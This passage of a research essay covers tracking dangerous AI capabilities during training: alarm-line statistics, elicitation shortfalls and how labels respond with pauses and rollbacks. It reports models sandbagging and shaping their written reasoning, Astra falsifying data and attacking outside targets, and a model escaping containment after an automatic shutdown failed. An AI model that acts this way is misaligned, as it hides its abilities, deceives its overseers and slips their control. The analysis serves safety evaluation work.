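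In that study, Chaudhary examined 2,419 deliberately wrong answers from two of the models. In 99.3% of them, the written reasoning showed signs of the strategy, and replacing it with reasoning from a normal run restored the right answer. Astra's reasoning is less dependable evidence because OpenAI found that the model's ability to control its written reasoning increased, particularly during RL. A monitor that works well on an early checkpoint may therefore work poorly on a late one, so it needs retesting as training proceeds.

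It would also help to give each checkpoint harmless tasks that need the same skills as the hazard tests. If a model keeps getting better at finding ordinary software bugs while its exploit score stays flat, the developer has a reason to investigate. The comparison could not prove sandbagging, because refusals or a broken tool can produce the same pattern.

### What automated tests find that experts miss

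Experts usually have little time with a new model. Apollo had three days with Astra, and AISI could not complete its agent-based tests of how well monitors can oversee the model. Rare behaviour is especially hard to find by hand. Astra falsified data in 17 of Apollo's 10,000 ordinary runs of a simulated research task, so someone who tried the task 20 times would have had about a 3% chance of seeing it.

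Software can also search for problems that nobody thought to test. In *Adaptively profiling models with task elicitation*, Brown, Balehannina and colleagues (2025) had one model write questions for another, keep the ones the second model answered badly, and group them into types of weakness. This produced hundreds of types, while earlier methods had found fewer than ten. The researchers tested models that are now old, on subjects such as law and forecasting, and looked for failures. A developer could adapt the method to look for unexpected successes on dangerous tasks, but would need a reliable way to check them.

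The two kinds of test are also less distinct in hacking than in biology. All but one of the flaws in Sandbox Bench were previously unknown, but a script could still score the test by checking whether Astra had retrieved a flag. Astra also used two unknown flaws during an automated test that OpenAI had built from recently published flaws.

Expert findings vary with the team and the set-up, as the difference between OpenAI and Irregular suggests. They vary just as much in tests of what a model chooses to do. OpenAI planted tempting targets outside the assigned task, and Astra never attacked them. AISI simulated a difficult hacking exercise in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, sometimes by trying to slip malicious code into other people's software. When AISI stated more clearly that the internet was off limits, Astra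 attacked outside targets in only 2 of 500 runs. Astra sometimes noticed that the exercise was simulated, so AISI does not know how far the result applies to real systems.

Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports wider doubts about the science and independence of outside evaluation. Variation between teams also makes it harder to track a model through training. If one team examines a checkpoint in March and another examines a later one in May, the developer can't tell how much of the difference in their findings comes from the model. A fixed automated suite covers less but uses the same questions each time.

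### The size of the whole gap

To measure the whole shortfall, a developer would run its suite on an early checkpoint, finish training the model, and then let experts work on that same model with a large budget. The studies above each measured only part of this. AISI varied the budget on finished models. *No Second Run* fine-tuned unfinished ones but used general benchmarks. OpenAI's experts measured how many hours Astra needed to break into real software, which can't be directly compared with a checkpoint's percentage score. Adding the gaps together would be misleading because they come from different models and may overlap.

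Without such a measurement, developers have mostly relied on cautious rules and judgement. The sixfold buffer that Anthropic used until 2024 was an exception. Since February 2026, the company's policy has put less weight on whether a model passes a threshold and more on an overall assessment of risk, according to *Section 2*, a summary of the Claude Mythos Preview system card. OpenAI counts refused biology questions as correct and applies stronger safeguards when it cannot rule out that a model has reached a capability threshold. Both companies can make such judgements before a release, when experts have examined the model, but a script that runs overnight on the latest checkpoint needs a number chosen in advance.

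## Setting an alarm line when scores are noisy

A script can compare each new score with an alarm line, but the score would differ slightly if the developer ran the same tests again. If the line is too close to the model's usual scores, random variation will cause repeated false alarms. If it is too high, the model may become dangerous before any score reaches it. The developer therefore has to know how much scores vary by chance before setting the line.

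### Where the variation comes from

Scores vary in part because a model usually picks its tokens with some randomness, so it may solve a task on one attempt and fail on the next. Scores also depend on the choice of tasks. A suite of 200 hacking tasks is a small sample of the possible tasks, and another 200 might have been easier.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula that covers both sources. If a model solves a share *p* of *n* independent tasks, with one attempt at each, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error) is

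√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

With 200 tasks and a 50% pass rate, that is 3.5 percentage points.

More attempts at each task reduce the randomness that comes from the model's answers, but not the randomness that comes from the choice of tasks. In an example from Miller, the model's chance of success is spread evenly across tasks from 0% to 100%, and the choice of tasks accounts for a third of the variance. Five attempts at each task would then cut the standard error from 3.5 points to 2.4, and no number of attempts could bring it below 2.0.

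The formula underestimates the standard error when tasks resemble each other. Suppose the 200 tasks consist of five on each of 40 computer systems, and a model that breaks into a system solves all five. The suite then has only 40 independent results, and its standard error is 7.9 points. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the simple one. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that the standard errors in typical evaluations are 40% to 60% too small. One of its precautions is to compare a model with itself. A developer can do the same by running the suite twice on one checkpoint, since any difference between the two scores must be noise.

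### Fluctuation between neighbouring checkpoints

Scores also vary because the model itself changes between tests. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) measured this variation across the last 30 checkpoints of several open models, spaced 1,000 training steps apart. On a set of science questions, the scores of 1-billion-parameter models varied over a range of 1.7 points. For a 32-billion-parameter model, the standard deviation was 3.7% of the average score on the programming test HumanEval and 1.2% on the knowledge test MMLU. For a model that scores 50%, 3.7% of the average is 1.9 points. These figures include any randomness in the answers.

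The researchers also trained 20 small models that differed only in their random starting weights or the order of their training data. Benchmarks on which these models' scores differed a lot also tended to fluctuate a lot within a single run. A developer can therefore roughly estimate the noise without training a second model. About 20 checkpoints were enough for a good estimate on most benchmarks. But those checkpoints came from the end of training, when scores are fairly flat, so earlier in a run the developer would have to subtract the upward trend first.

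Averaging scores from different tests can smooth out fluctuations. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) ran the last tenth of one training run three times, with different data each time. The average over ten benchmarks had a standard deviation of only 0.1 points, although scores on one of the ten differed by up to 1.7 points. A hazard suite can't fully benefit from averaging, because an average of hacking and biology scores could hide a rise in one of them.

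Short fine-tunes of each checkpoint add their own noise. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated a fine-tune, changing only the random seed, and the scores varied roughly twice as much as the usual sampling error would suggest. A developer that fine-tunes each checkpoint once could easily mistake this variation for a change in the checkpoint. Using the same seed for every checkpoint may not cancel the error, because the seed may affect two checkpoints differently.

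A fluctuation in scores can reflect a real change in capability, though. If one checkpoint really is better at hacking than those before and after it, an alarm is correct about that checkpoint, and anyone who stole it would get that stronger hacking ability.

### How false alarms add up

Suppose a model's true pass rate stays at 50% for 500 evaluated checkpoints, and the developer sets the alarm line two standard errors higher, at 57%. Chance alone pushes the score past the line in 2.3% of tests, which produces about 11 false alarms over the whole run. If the model also fluctuates by 1.9 points, the total rises to about 19.

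The developer could raise the line until the chance of any false alarm in the run is 5%. Each test can then have only about a 1 in 10,000 chance of a false alarm, which puts the line 3.7 standard errors, or 13 points, above the true rate. Raising the line also slows detection. If the model's true rate rose by 7 points and stayed there, the alarm would take 23 checkpoints on average to go off.

Requiring two scores in a row above 57% is a better compromise. The chance that noise alone puts both above the line is 2.3% of 2.3%, so the expected number of false alarms in the run falls to about 0.3. After a real rise of 7 points, the rule takes six checkpoints on average to raise an alarm.

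### What reusing the same tasks changes

The calculation for two alarms in a row assumes that errors at different checkpoints are independent, but they aren't when every checkpoint gets the same tasks. If the 200 tasks happen to be easier than typical ones, they raise the score at every checkpoint. In Miller's example, a suite could well be 2 points too easy, and the 57% line would then produce about 20 false alarms in 500 tests. If the suite were 2 points too hard, there would be fewer than one. The average over all possible suites is still 11, but the alarms cluster, so the expected number of double alarms rises from 0.3 to about 1.2.

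Wang (2025) points out in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that a plot of scores during training doesn't show this error. The curve can look smooth while every point is too high or too low by a similar amount.

Reusing tasks does, however, make it much easier to tell whether the model has changed. Suppose one checkpoint solves 100 of the 200 tasks and a later one solves 114. If the developer treats the scores as unrelated, the 7-point difference has a standard error of 5 points and could easily be chance. In a paired comparison, the developer compares the two checkpoints' results on each task. Say the later checkpoint solves 32 tasks that the earlier one failed, and fails 18 that the earlier one solved. The other 150 results are the same and add no noise to the difference, so the standard error falls to about √50 / 200, or 3.5 points, which is half the 7-point rise.

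Averaging lets paired comparisons detect even smaller differences. On HumanEval, which has 164 problems, Wang calculates that two models must differ by 11 points for an unpaired comparison to detect the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Pairing reduces this to 8 points, and also averaging over repeated answers to each problem reduces it to between 2 and 4. Wang also compared two training runs that started from the same checkpoint, using 500 software-repair tasks. The paired difference between the runs was 1.7 standard errors, and it rose to 3.5 when Wang averaged each task's results over five consecutive checkpoints.

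Pairing measures the change between checkpoints, so it doesn't show by itself whether a model has reached the level marked by an alarm line. A developer can address this by comparing the new model with an older one whose dangers experts have already assessed. If both models attempt the same tasks, much of the error from the choice of tasks cancels. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, describes such comparisons as a common way to judge whether a new model needs deeper evaluation. These comparisons work less well if the new model is good at different tasks from the old one.

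### Adding up small rises

An alarm based on single scores ignores the history of the run. Ten scores in a row slightly above normal are strong evidence of a rise, even if none of them reaches the line. Factories have the same problem when a machine slowly drifts out of adjustment, and many use a cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart to detect it. For each test *t*, the developer calculates *y*<sub>t</sub>, the number of standard errors by which the score exceeds a baseline, and updates a running total:

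*S*<sub>t</sub> = max(0, *S*<sub>t−1</sub> + *y*<sub>t</sub> − *k*).

The total starts at zero, and the developer raises an alarm when it exceeds a limit, *h*. The allowance, *k*, is usually half the rise that the developer wants to detect, so ordinary scores tend to bring the total back towards zero. With *k* = ½ and *h* = 5, if a model always scores one standard error above the baseline, the total rises by ½ per test and passes the limit at the 11th test.

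According to *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter on quality control, the chart with these settings takes an average of about 10 tests to detect a shift of one standard error. A rule that raises an alarm on any single result three standard errors from normal takes an average of 44 tests and gives more false alarms. The table applies the same method to the 500 checkpoints, assuming independent errors and counting only alarms about rises.

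| Alarm rule | False alarms in 500 tests | Average tests to detect a 3.5-point rise | Average tests to detect a 7-point rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| One score 7 points above normal | 11 | 6 | 2 |
| Two scores in a row 7 points above normal | 0.3 | 46 | 6 |
| One score 13 points above normal | 0.05 | about 300 | 23 |
| CUSUM with *k* = ½ and *h* = 5 | 0.5 | 10 | 4 |

A single-score rule can detect a very large jump faster than CUSUM, so factories often run both, according to the chapter. The chapter also describes starting the total at *h*/2 instead of zero after a stoppage. This cuts the time to detect a one-standard-error shift from about 10 tests to 6, while making false alarms only slightly more frequent. A developer could do the same when it resumes training after investigating an alarm.

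Raising *h* makes false alarms rarer but delays real ones. *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), which uses CUSUM to decide when a model has reasoned for long enough, gives a rule for choosing *h* in the likelihood-based version of CUSUM. If *h* is the natural logarithm of γ, a false alarm takes at least γ tests to occur on average. Making that minimum ten times as long adds 2.3 to *h*, which delays the detection of a rise of one standard error by about five checkpoints.

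Factory measurements are supposed to stay constant, but a developer expects a model to improve during training. A CUSUM chart with a baseline from early in the run would therefore raise an alarm about ordinary progress. To avoid this, the developer can set the baseline at a level it considers safe and choose *k* so that the total grows only when scores are more than halfway from the baseline to the alarm line. It can also compare each score with a forecast and look for faster progress than expected. The baseline also has to come from the same tasks as the later scores, because CUSUM would add any constant error in the suite to its total at every test.

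### Tests that allow for repeated checking

A sequential test can limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however many times the developer checks. *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) describes a version that multiplies likelihood ratios. Each ratio is the probability of a result if the model has improved, divided by its probability if the model hasn't.

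Suppose the developer wants to distinguish a 57% pass rate from a 50% one. Each solved task multiplies the running evidence by 0.57/0.50, or 1.14, and each failed task by 0.43/0.50, or 0.86. A checkpoint that solves 114 of 200 tasks multiplies the evidence by about 7. Two such checkpoints in a row multiply it by about 51.

*Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) compares this kind of evidence to the winnings of someone who bets against the "no change" hypothesis in a fair game, where large winnings are unlikely if the hypothesis is true. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) gives the limit, known as Ville's inequality. If nothing has changed, the chance that the evidence ever reaches *c* is at most 1/*c*. Setting the alarm line at 20 therefore keeps the chance of a false alarm over the whole run to at most 5%, whether the developer tests 50 checkpoints or 5,000.

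This guarantee delays the alarm for a model that improves late. Each checkpoint that solves 100 of the 200 tasks multiplies the evidence by about 0.14. After ten such checkpoints, the evidence is so low that the model would need about 12 checkpoints at 57% to trigger the alarm. CUSUM avoids this by never letting its total fall below zero, but it limits only how often false alarms occur, not the chance of ever having one. CUSUM seems the better choice for a long training run. The sequential test suits a short, specific question, such as whether the model has improved since the start of an RL stage.

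### When successes are rare

When a model solves nothing, *p* is zero, so the formula wrongly gives a standard error of zero. A model with a true success rate of 3% would still have about a 5% chance of failing 100 times in a row. After *n* failures and no successes, the 95% upper bound on the true success rate is about 3/*n*.

The bound is much looser for a single task than for the whole suite. With five attempts at each of 200 tasks and no successes, the average success rate is probably below 0.3%. Any one task has had only five attempts, so the model's success rate on it could still be as high as 45%. The developer could pool attempts from 20 neighbouring checkpoints to lower that limit to 3%, if the model's ability hardly changed between them.

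Over a long training run, a first success may also be luck. If a model's success rate on a task stays at 1 in 1,000 throughout training, and each of 500 checkpoints makes five attempts, there is a 92% chance of at least one success. That success shows that the model can occasionally do the task, but not that it has just improved. The developer can compare success rates by running the task a hundred times on that checkpoint and a hundred times on an earlier one. For the hardest tasks, it makes sense to treat any verified first success as an alarm, whatever the average score.

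Some failures are too rare to show up in any practical number of test attempts. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the probability that each of many prompts would produce a harmful behaviour, such as help with a dangerous chemical synthesis. The highest probability they found rose predictably as they tried more prompts. They used this pattern to forecast behaviour across up to 1,000 times as many prompts as they had tested.

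### From a capability threshold to an alarm line

Statistics can tell the developer when a score has really changed, but not which score is dangerous. To set the alarm line, the developer can start from the score that a model at the capability threshold would get with strong elicitation, and subtract a margin for each reason that the automated score might give too late a warning:

alarm line = threshold score − shortfall − growth − noise.

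Suppose experts judge that a model able to solve 65% of the hacking tasks would be at the capability threshold.

- **Shortfall.** The automated suite brings out less ability than experts can, say 20 points less.
- **Growth.** The score rises by 0.2 points per checkpoint, and 30 checkpoints will pass before a full assessment is finished. That adds 6 points.
- **Noise.** With five attempts per task, the standard error is 2.4 points. Allowing 1.64 standard errors, or about 4 points, gives a 95% chance that an unlucky score will still reach the line in time.

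The alarm line is therefore 65 − 20 − 6 − 4 = 35%. The shortfall is by far the least certain of these numbers. If it could be anywhere from 10 to 30 points, the line could fall between 25% and 45%. Running more attempts to reduce the noise by a point would make little difference.

Subtracting points also stops working near the bottom of the scale. If the capability threshold were solving 20% of a set of very hard tasks, the same margins would put the alarm line below zero. The developer would then need easier tasks that models start to solve before they become dangerous. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) similarly recommends testing skill levels within a margin of the critical one to track the model's progress.

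Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, offer a mathematical reason for the margin. They put dangers on a single scale, and assume that tests detect ability at each level at some rate *r* and never overestimate the model. If *r* is constant, the chance that the tests detect that a model has passed a given level is

1 − e<sup>−*rd*</sup>,

where *d* is how far past that level the model really is. At the level itself, the chance is zero. To have a 95% chance of an alarm by the time the model becomes dangerous, the developer must put the alarm line 3/*r* below the danger level. Weaker tests have a lower *r* and need a larger margin. The model is theoretical, and nobody knows *r* for a real hazard suite, but it shows why an alarm line at the danger level itself would come too late.

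### METR's draft thresholds

METR's template for companies behind the frontier shows how a developer might write such lines into a policy, using "pre-hazard thresholds" on inexpensive tests of biology, hacking and AI research. Each company fills in its own threshold scores, which METR says should be significantly below those of human experts and of reference models from early 2024. For one multiple-choice test of laboratory protocols, the template lists scores of 79% for human experts, 73.1% for OpenAI's o1-preview and 57.4% for GPT-4o. A company following this advice would set its line well below 57%.

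If a model reaches any one of the lines, the company must notify its chief executive and an outside auditor, and start more intensive evaluations and stronger safeguards. This protects against a model that becomes dangerous in only one field, but each extra test adds another chance of a false alarm. With four independent tests, each with a line two standard errors above the model's true level, the 500 checkpoints would produce about 45 false alarms, compared with 11 for a single test. METR designed the lines to mark a lasting move to stricter rules, so if a company used them that way, the main harm from a false alarm would be starting those rules too early.

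Under the template, companies would also publish two scores for each hazardous capability. An "early warning threshold" is a score below which the company is confident that the model has not reached the dangerous level. A "hazardous capability indicator" is the company's best estimate of what a model at that level would score. Outsiders could then see the company's total safety margin, which is the gap between the two scores, and ask how the company chose it. *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024) proposes a similar pair, with a "yellow line" for early warning set below a "red line" for danger, and Google DeepMind's alert thresholds serve much the same purpose.

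### How low to set the line

The main argument for a low line is that a missed alarm can do much more harm than a false one. A false alarm wastes time and money on an unnecessary assessment, but after a missed one, the developer may keep training a dangerous model without adequate security. Because the shortfall is so uncertain, a developer that wants to be safe has to assume it is large and set a lower line.

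However, an alarm line can be too low to be useful. If a run produces 11 false alarms and one real one, staff who have investigated several false ones may start to dismiss them all. Staff also can't repeat a full assessment that often if each one takes a month.

The developer can keep a low line with fewer false alarms by automatically repeating the test before alerting staff. In the example with a line at 57%, the script could run 200 new tasks on the same checkpoint and alert staff only if the second score is at least 53.5%. That would reduce the false alarms in the run from 11 to about two. If the model's true pass rate had risen to 57%, the second test would confirm the alarm 84% of the time. The second test needs new tasks because a suite that is slightly too easy would probably give another high score if reused.

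The developer should set the alarm line, the number of repeats and the treatment of borderline scores before training starts. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* similarly argues that experts should agree on capability thresholds when they design an evaluation rather than debate them while it is under way. If nobody has written down that 35% is an alarm, a team that is behind schedule could easily explain away a score of 36%.

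## What happens after an alarm during training

When a checkpoint's score reaches the alarm line, the model may have become more dangerous, or the score may have risen only because someone changed the grader. Such faults are easy to check for, so it makes sense to rerun the evaluation first and pause training only if the alarm holds up. The table lists the main responses in rough order of cost.

| Response | Who decides | Time needed |
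|---|---|---|
| Rerun the suite | Evaluation staff | Hours |
| Check for faults | Evaluation staff | A day or two |
| Elicit harder | Evaluation staff | Days to two weeks |
| Start a full assessment | OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group; Anthropic's internal experts and executives | About a month |
| Tighten security and internal access | Company leaders | Same day for extra monitoring, weeks for new isolation |
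| Stop some workloads | Staff on call in an emergency, otherwise company leaders | Under a minute to stop, sometimes weeks to restart |
| Pause the run | Company leaders | 11 days to two weeks in OpenAI's 2026 pauses |
| Roll back to an earlier checkpoint | Company leaders | As long as it takes to repeat the discarded training |

Under OpenAI's framework, the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer judge whether a risk assessment is adequate and what it means for further development. Staff can rerun tests, look for faults and improve elicitation as ordinary technical work, without asking either group.

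### From a rerun to a full assessment

In the running example, repeating the agent suite on one checkpoint takes about 0.1% of the training compute, so the developer can do this after every alarm. If the second score is also high, the developer next looks for a fault. Broken tools and time-outs lower scores, so they rarely explain an alarm. More likely causes are a more lenient grader, an answer left in the test environment, or cheating. Engineers can test the unchanging reference model again and read the transcripts of the newly solved tasks. If a checkpoint has solved 14 new tasks, with five attempts at each, they have at most 70 successful transcripts to read, which takes about 12 hours at ten minutes each.

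Stronger elicitation then helps evaluators estimate how soon the model will reach the capability threshold. Suppose again that the threshold is 65% with strong elicitation, the checkpoint has scored 35% on the automated suite, and scores rise by 0.2 points per checkpoint. Evaluators retest the same checkpoint with better tools and a larger token budget. If it scores 45%, it is 20 points below the threshold, or about 100 checkpoints away. If it scores 58%, it is about 35 checkpoints away, and a full assessment that lasts 30 checkpoints would finish only about five checkpoints before the threshold. The real margin could be smaller. AISI found that newer models gain more from a large token budget, so the score with strong elicitation may rise faster than the automated score.

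The developer can keep training during the full assessment, but it should decide beforehand the checkpoint at which training must stop if there is still no result. Otherwise, training will continue by default for as long as the assessment is delayed.

### Restricting, pausing and rolling back

Saved copies of the model still exist after training is paused, so the developer should protect the weights and limit staff access before it knows whether the alarm is real. These steps take more work than rerunning the evaluation, but they are easy to reverse if the alarm is false. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra. The measures it listed included stronger protection and encryption of the weights, and restricted network and tool access.

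Stopping individual workloads limits the disruption because work that already meets the stricter standard can continue. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job. Restarting takes longer because someone has to confirm that each workload is safe.

Pausing the whole run is also technically simple, because training can resume from a recovery checkpoint. The main drawbacks are idle processors and a later release.

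In a rollback, the developer abandons the latest weights and continues from an earlier checkpoint. If an alarm occurs at the 27th of 100 equally spaced checkpoints and the developer returns to the 20th, the developer loses 7% of the run's planned compute. Training on the same data would probably bring the skill back, so a rollback makes sense only if the developer also changes the data or the tasks. The abandoned weights still have the skill, so the developer needs to delete or protect them.

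The closest recent case involved a model's behaviour rather than a capability score. After a research model got out of its training environment on September 20, 2026, OpenAI decided not to resume training it and planned a new run with further alignment work, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). A new run uses more compute than a rollback if it starts from an earlier point in training.

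### The Astra case, by date

OpenAI's restrictions on Astra are the clearest recent example of a developer slowing work on an unfinished model because of its abilities. Axios suggested this could be the first time a frontier company had committed to slowing work on one of its models over cyber concerns. But the restrictions overlapped with OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face break-in, which did not involve Astra.

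In late July, OpenAI began a two-week pause in training to improve security and monitoring after the break-in. The date comes from Kahn (2026), *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*.

On August 7, OpenAI announced its finding about Astra, within a day of reaching it. The company paused internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet the stricter security requirements but continued other work on the model. It also told the White House that it planned to delay the release.

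On August 18, OpenAI disclosed the two-week pause in RL and said that its largest planned RL run was still on hold. Meanwhile, it was using smaller runs to test its safeguards and gather evidence about how the models behaved.

**August 28.** The large run restarted under new safety and security requirements.

**September 1.** OpenAI announced that Astra met the Critical threshold. It was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

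The two-week pause followed the security incident and, by Kahn's dates, began before the finding about Astra, so it is not a clear example of a checkpoint score stopping a training run. The August 7 finding did stop some work on Astra, but it drew on expert assessments as well as test results.

The reasons for holding the largest run are harder to separate. OpenAI's August 18 announcement cites both the break-in and the finding about Astra. In Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, the company says its new measures were not simply a reaction to the break-in. In an interview that thezvi quotes, Sam Altman, its chief executive, also cited unreleased models' "various degrees of misalignment", which a test of hacking ability would not have measured.

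The large run restarted four days before OpenAI announced the Critical rating. This is consistent with the company's framework, which does not forbid training a Critical model if the safeguards are adequate. A developer can meet such a rule by improving its security, even if the model's scores stay high.

### How Google DeepMind and Anthropic responded

In 2025, Google DeepMind reported in a model card that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for the company's first level of cyber risk, at which a model could make serious attacks far cheaper. The model had not reached the level itself. In response, the company planned to test cyber abilities more often and sped up work on safeguards. Later that year, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached an early warning threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company released it with additional safeguards while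 continuing to assess the risk.

Under the 2025 version of the company's framework, internal councils reviewed the plan for responding to such an alert. This arrangement gives the company time to prepare, but reaching an alert threshold does not by itself stop training or release.

Anthropic faced a similar decision in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4. Unlike with earlier models, it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold for giving significant help with such weapons to people with basic technical training. Anthropic activated its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections and released the model with them, without waiting to determine whether it had reached the threshold.

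Under Anthropic's current policy, these protections include classifiers that block dangerous requests, with exemptions for trusted users. Anthropic tests the classifiers through red-teaming and pays outsiders who find ways around them. The protections also include security controls against theft of the weights.

Anthropic treated uncertainty about whether Claude Opus 4 had crossed the threshold as enough to justify stronger safeguards, which avoided a long dispute over the question. OpenAI did much the same with Astra on August 7. This approach works only if the safeguards are ready, or nearly ready, when the alarm comes. Anthropic could release Claude Opus 4 on schedule with its protections in place, whereas OpenAI had to hold back work on Astra while it built more secure environments. An early alarm is useful partly because it gives the developer time to build safeguards before they are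 needed.

### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

OpenAI has a strict rule for one kind of alarm during training, though that alarm concerns behaviour rather than capabilities. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. If its monitoring system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

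A developer could adopt the same default for capability alarms. If an investigation was inconclusive, the developer would act without anyone having to prove that the model was dangerous or persuade an executive to intervene. For example, the developer could restrict access to the checkpoint immediately, then start a full assessment unless staff found a fault within three days. If the assessment had not cleared the model 30 checkpoints later, the developer would pause training.

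During the September 20 escape, the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, but the automatic shutdown failed, according to TechSpot. The run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it manually. Control Room addresses this by stopping models through the shared infrastructure that runs them. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on OpenAI's safeguards, explains that this works even if a researcher's own program has no stop function. A developer that relies on a pause after capability alarms should rehearse it before an alarm occurs.

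But 30 minutes is far too short to investigate a capability alarm. Staff can read a log to see whether an agent reached the internet, but OpenAI's experts needed days of testing to find out whether a model could break into well-defended systems, and their answer still depended on judgement. If the developer required conclusive proof within 30 minutes that a capability alarm was false, almost every such alarm would stop the run.

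A checkpoint with a new skill is also usually less urgent than an escaped agent, which may be attacking someone's computer while staff investigate. The checkpoint does no immediate harm if it is in secure storage, so the developer can usually take a few days to check the score. Someone could still steal or misuse it, so the developer has to restrict access right away.

The two alarms also require different activities to stop. In September, OpenAI suspended evaluations as well as training, and kept its most capable models from using tools. This was sensible because the escape had exposed a weakness in the isolation. After a capability alarm, the developer needs to continue evaluations to learn whether the alarm was justified, so it should be able to pause training without pausing evaluations.

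### What a pause costs

OpenAI has not published the cost of its pauses, but hardware prices allow a rough estimate. The RE-Bench costs given earlier work out to about $2.50 per hour for each high-end processor. A $100 million training run that lasts 100 days costs $1 million a day, which pays for about 16,700 processors at that price. If all of them sat idle for two weeks, the developer would lose $14 million. On a cluster of 100,000 processors, the loss would be $84 million.

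A company that owns its processors can use their purchase price instead. NVIDIA's H100, a processor widely used for training, has sold for roughly $30,000. Spread over four years of use, that price comes to about $290 per processor for two weeks.

| Two-week pause | 16,700 processors | 100,000 processors |
|---|---|---|
| All idle, at the rental price | $14 million | $84 million |
| All idle, at the purchase price spread over four years | $4.8 million | $29 million |
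| A quarter idle, at the rental price | $3.5 million | $21 million |

The purchase figures leave out buildings, networks and staff. None of the figures includes revenue lost when a model comes out late or customers move to a competitor. Those losses could exceed the cost of the idle hardware. But some hardware can stay in use during a pause. In August, OpenAI continued smaller training runs and evaluations, and a developer can also move processors to other projects.

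Pausing for false alarms quickly becomes expensive. If each of the 11 false alarms in the earlier 500-checkpoint example caused a two-week pause, the pauses would total 154 days and cost $154 million with 16,700 processors. Repeating the test on new tasks would reduce this to about two pauses and $28 million. With further checks for faults and stronger elicitation, the developer might avoid most of the remaining pauses.

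A missed alarm could cost much more than a pause. A $14 million pause breaks even if it removes a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $14 billion loss, though nobody can estimate that chance precisely. The developer pays for the pause, but much of the loss would probably fall on people outside the company. A developer that counts only its own costs will therefore pause less often than would be best for everyone.

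### The dispute over promising to pause

The main argument for a binding rule is that commercial pressure is greatest when an alarm occurs. Managers then know how much the delay will cost, but the danger is uncertain and a competitor may be about to release its own model. If the company agrees on the rule before training begins, it can weigh the benefits and drawbacks before anyone has a deadline to meet. Most of the safety policies that METR compared contain a promise to halt development.

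A rule that stops the run at every alarm also gives teams a reason to set the alarm line higher or put less effort into elicitation. This is a reason to make the first responses less disruptive and to let people who do not manage the training run choose the line. Good rules are also difficult to write years ahead. A pause tied to a benchmark that later saturates would stop every new model, whether or not it was dangerous.

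Until February 2026, Anthropic promised to halt training if its safeguards fell short, even if other developers continued. It dropped that promise, arguing that the risk to society depends on what all developers do. If one company paused while others continued with weak protections, Anthropic argues, the least careful companies would set the pace of development, and the company that paused could no longer do safety research on leading models. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but is likely enough to prepare for.

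The company therefore separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. It commits to follow the stricter recommendations when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can normally approve a risk report themselves, but the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve it if the company goes ahead with a risky model largely because rivals' models pose similar dangers anyway.

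Anthropic's argument against pausing alone is strong for an indefinite pause, during which a less careful rival could overtake the company and stay ahead. It is weaker for a two-week pause to repair security. OpenAI paused on its own in the summer of 2026 and still released Astra afterwards. Every developer can also make the same argument about the others, and if they all do, none will stop. Anthropic would prefer third parties to judge the safety of all relevant developers, which would remove this excuse, but no such system covers them all yet.

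The two companies also disagreed about whether a pause was necessary. Anthropic said its own guardrails prevent the kind of misaligned behaviour that may require one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), published the day after OpenAI's August 18 disclosure. Their positions were closer by September 12. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies endorsed slower development that day, even at a cost.

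OpenAI has since accepted part of Anthropic's reasoning. In November, it argued that a company holding back alone can fall behind competitors, and said its own pauses had this drawback. It proposed shared thresholds at which every developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before continuing. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* points out that the proposal doesn't specify the first threshold or the evidence needed to pass the first check, which would concern how well people can monitor the model. Without those details, a company could endorse the plan and still decide for itself whether to stop.

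A shared pause rule may also be legally risky. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants a waiver from US antitrust law so that companies can coordinate a slowdown. Nine days after the companies endorsed slower development, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Scripps News, 2026) reported a lawsuit claiming that they had coordinated to slow AI development, potentially harming paying subscribers. A company that adopts a pause rule independently should be less exposed to such claims, but it has no assurance that its rivals will pause too.

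## How reusing the same tests biases the scores

When a developer reuses the same tests, the scores can become misleading. Test items may get into the training data, staff may use the scores to choose data, settings or checkpoints, and the developer may train the model on tasks that closely resemble the tests. Without any of these, a developer can run the same 200 tasks on 500 checkpoints without teaching the model anything.

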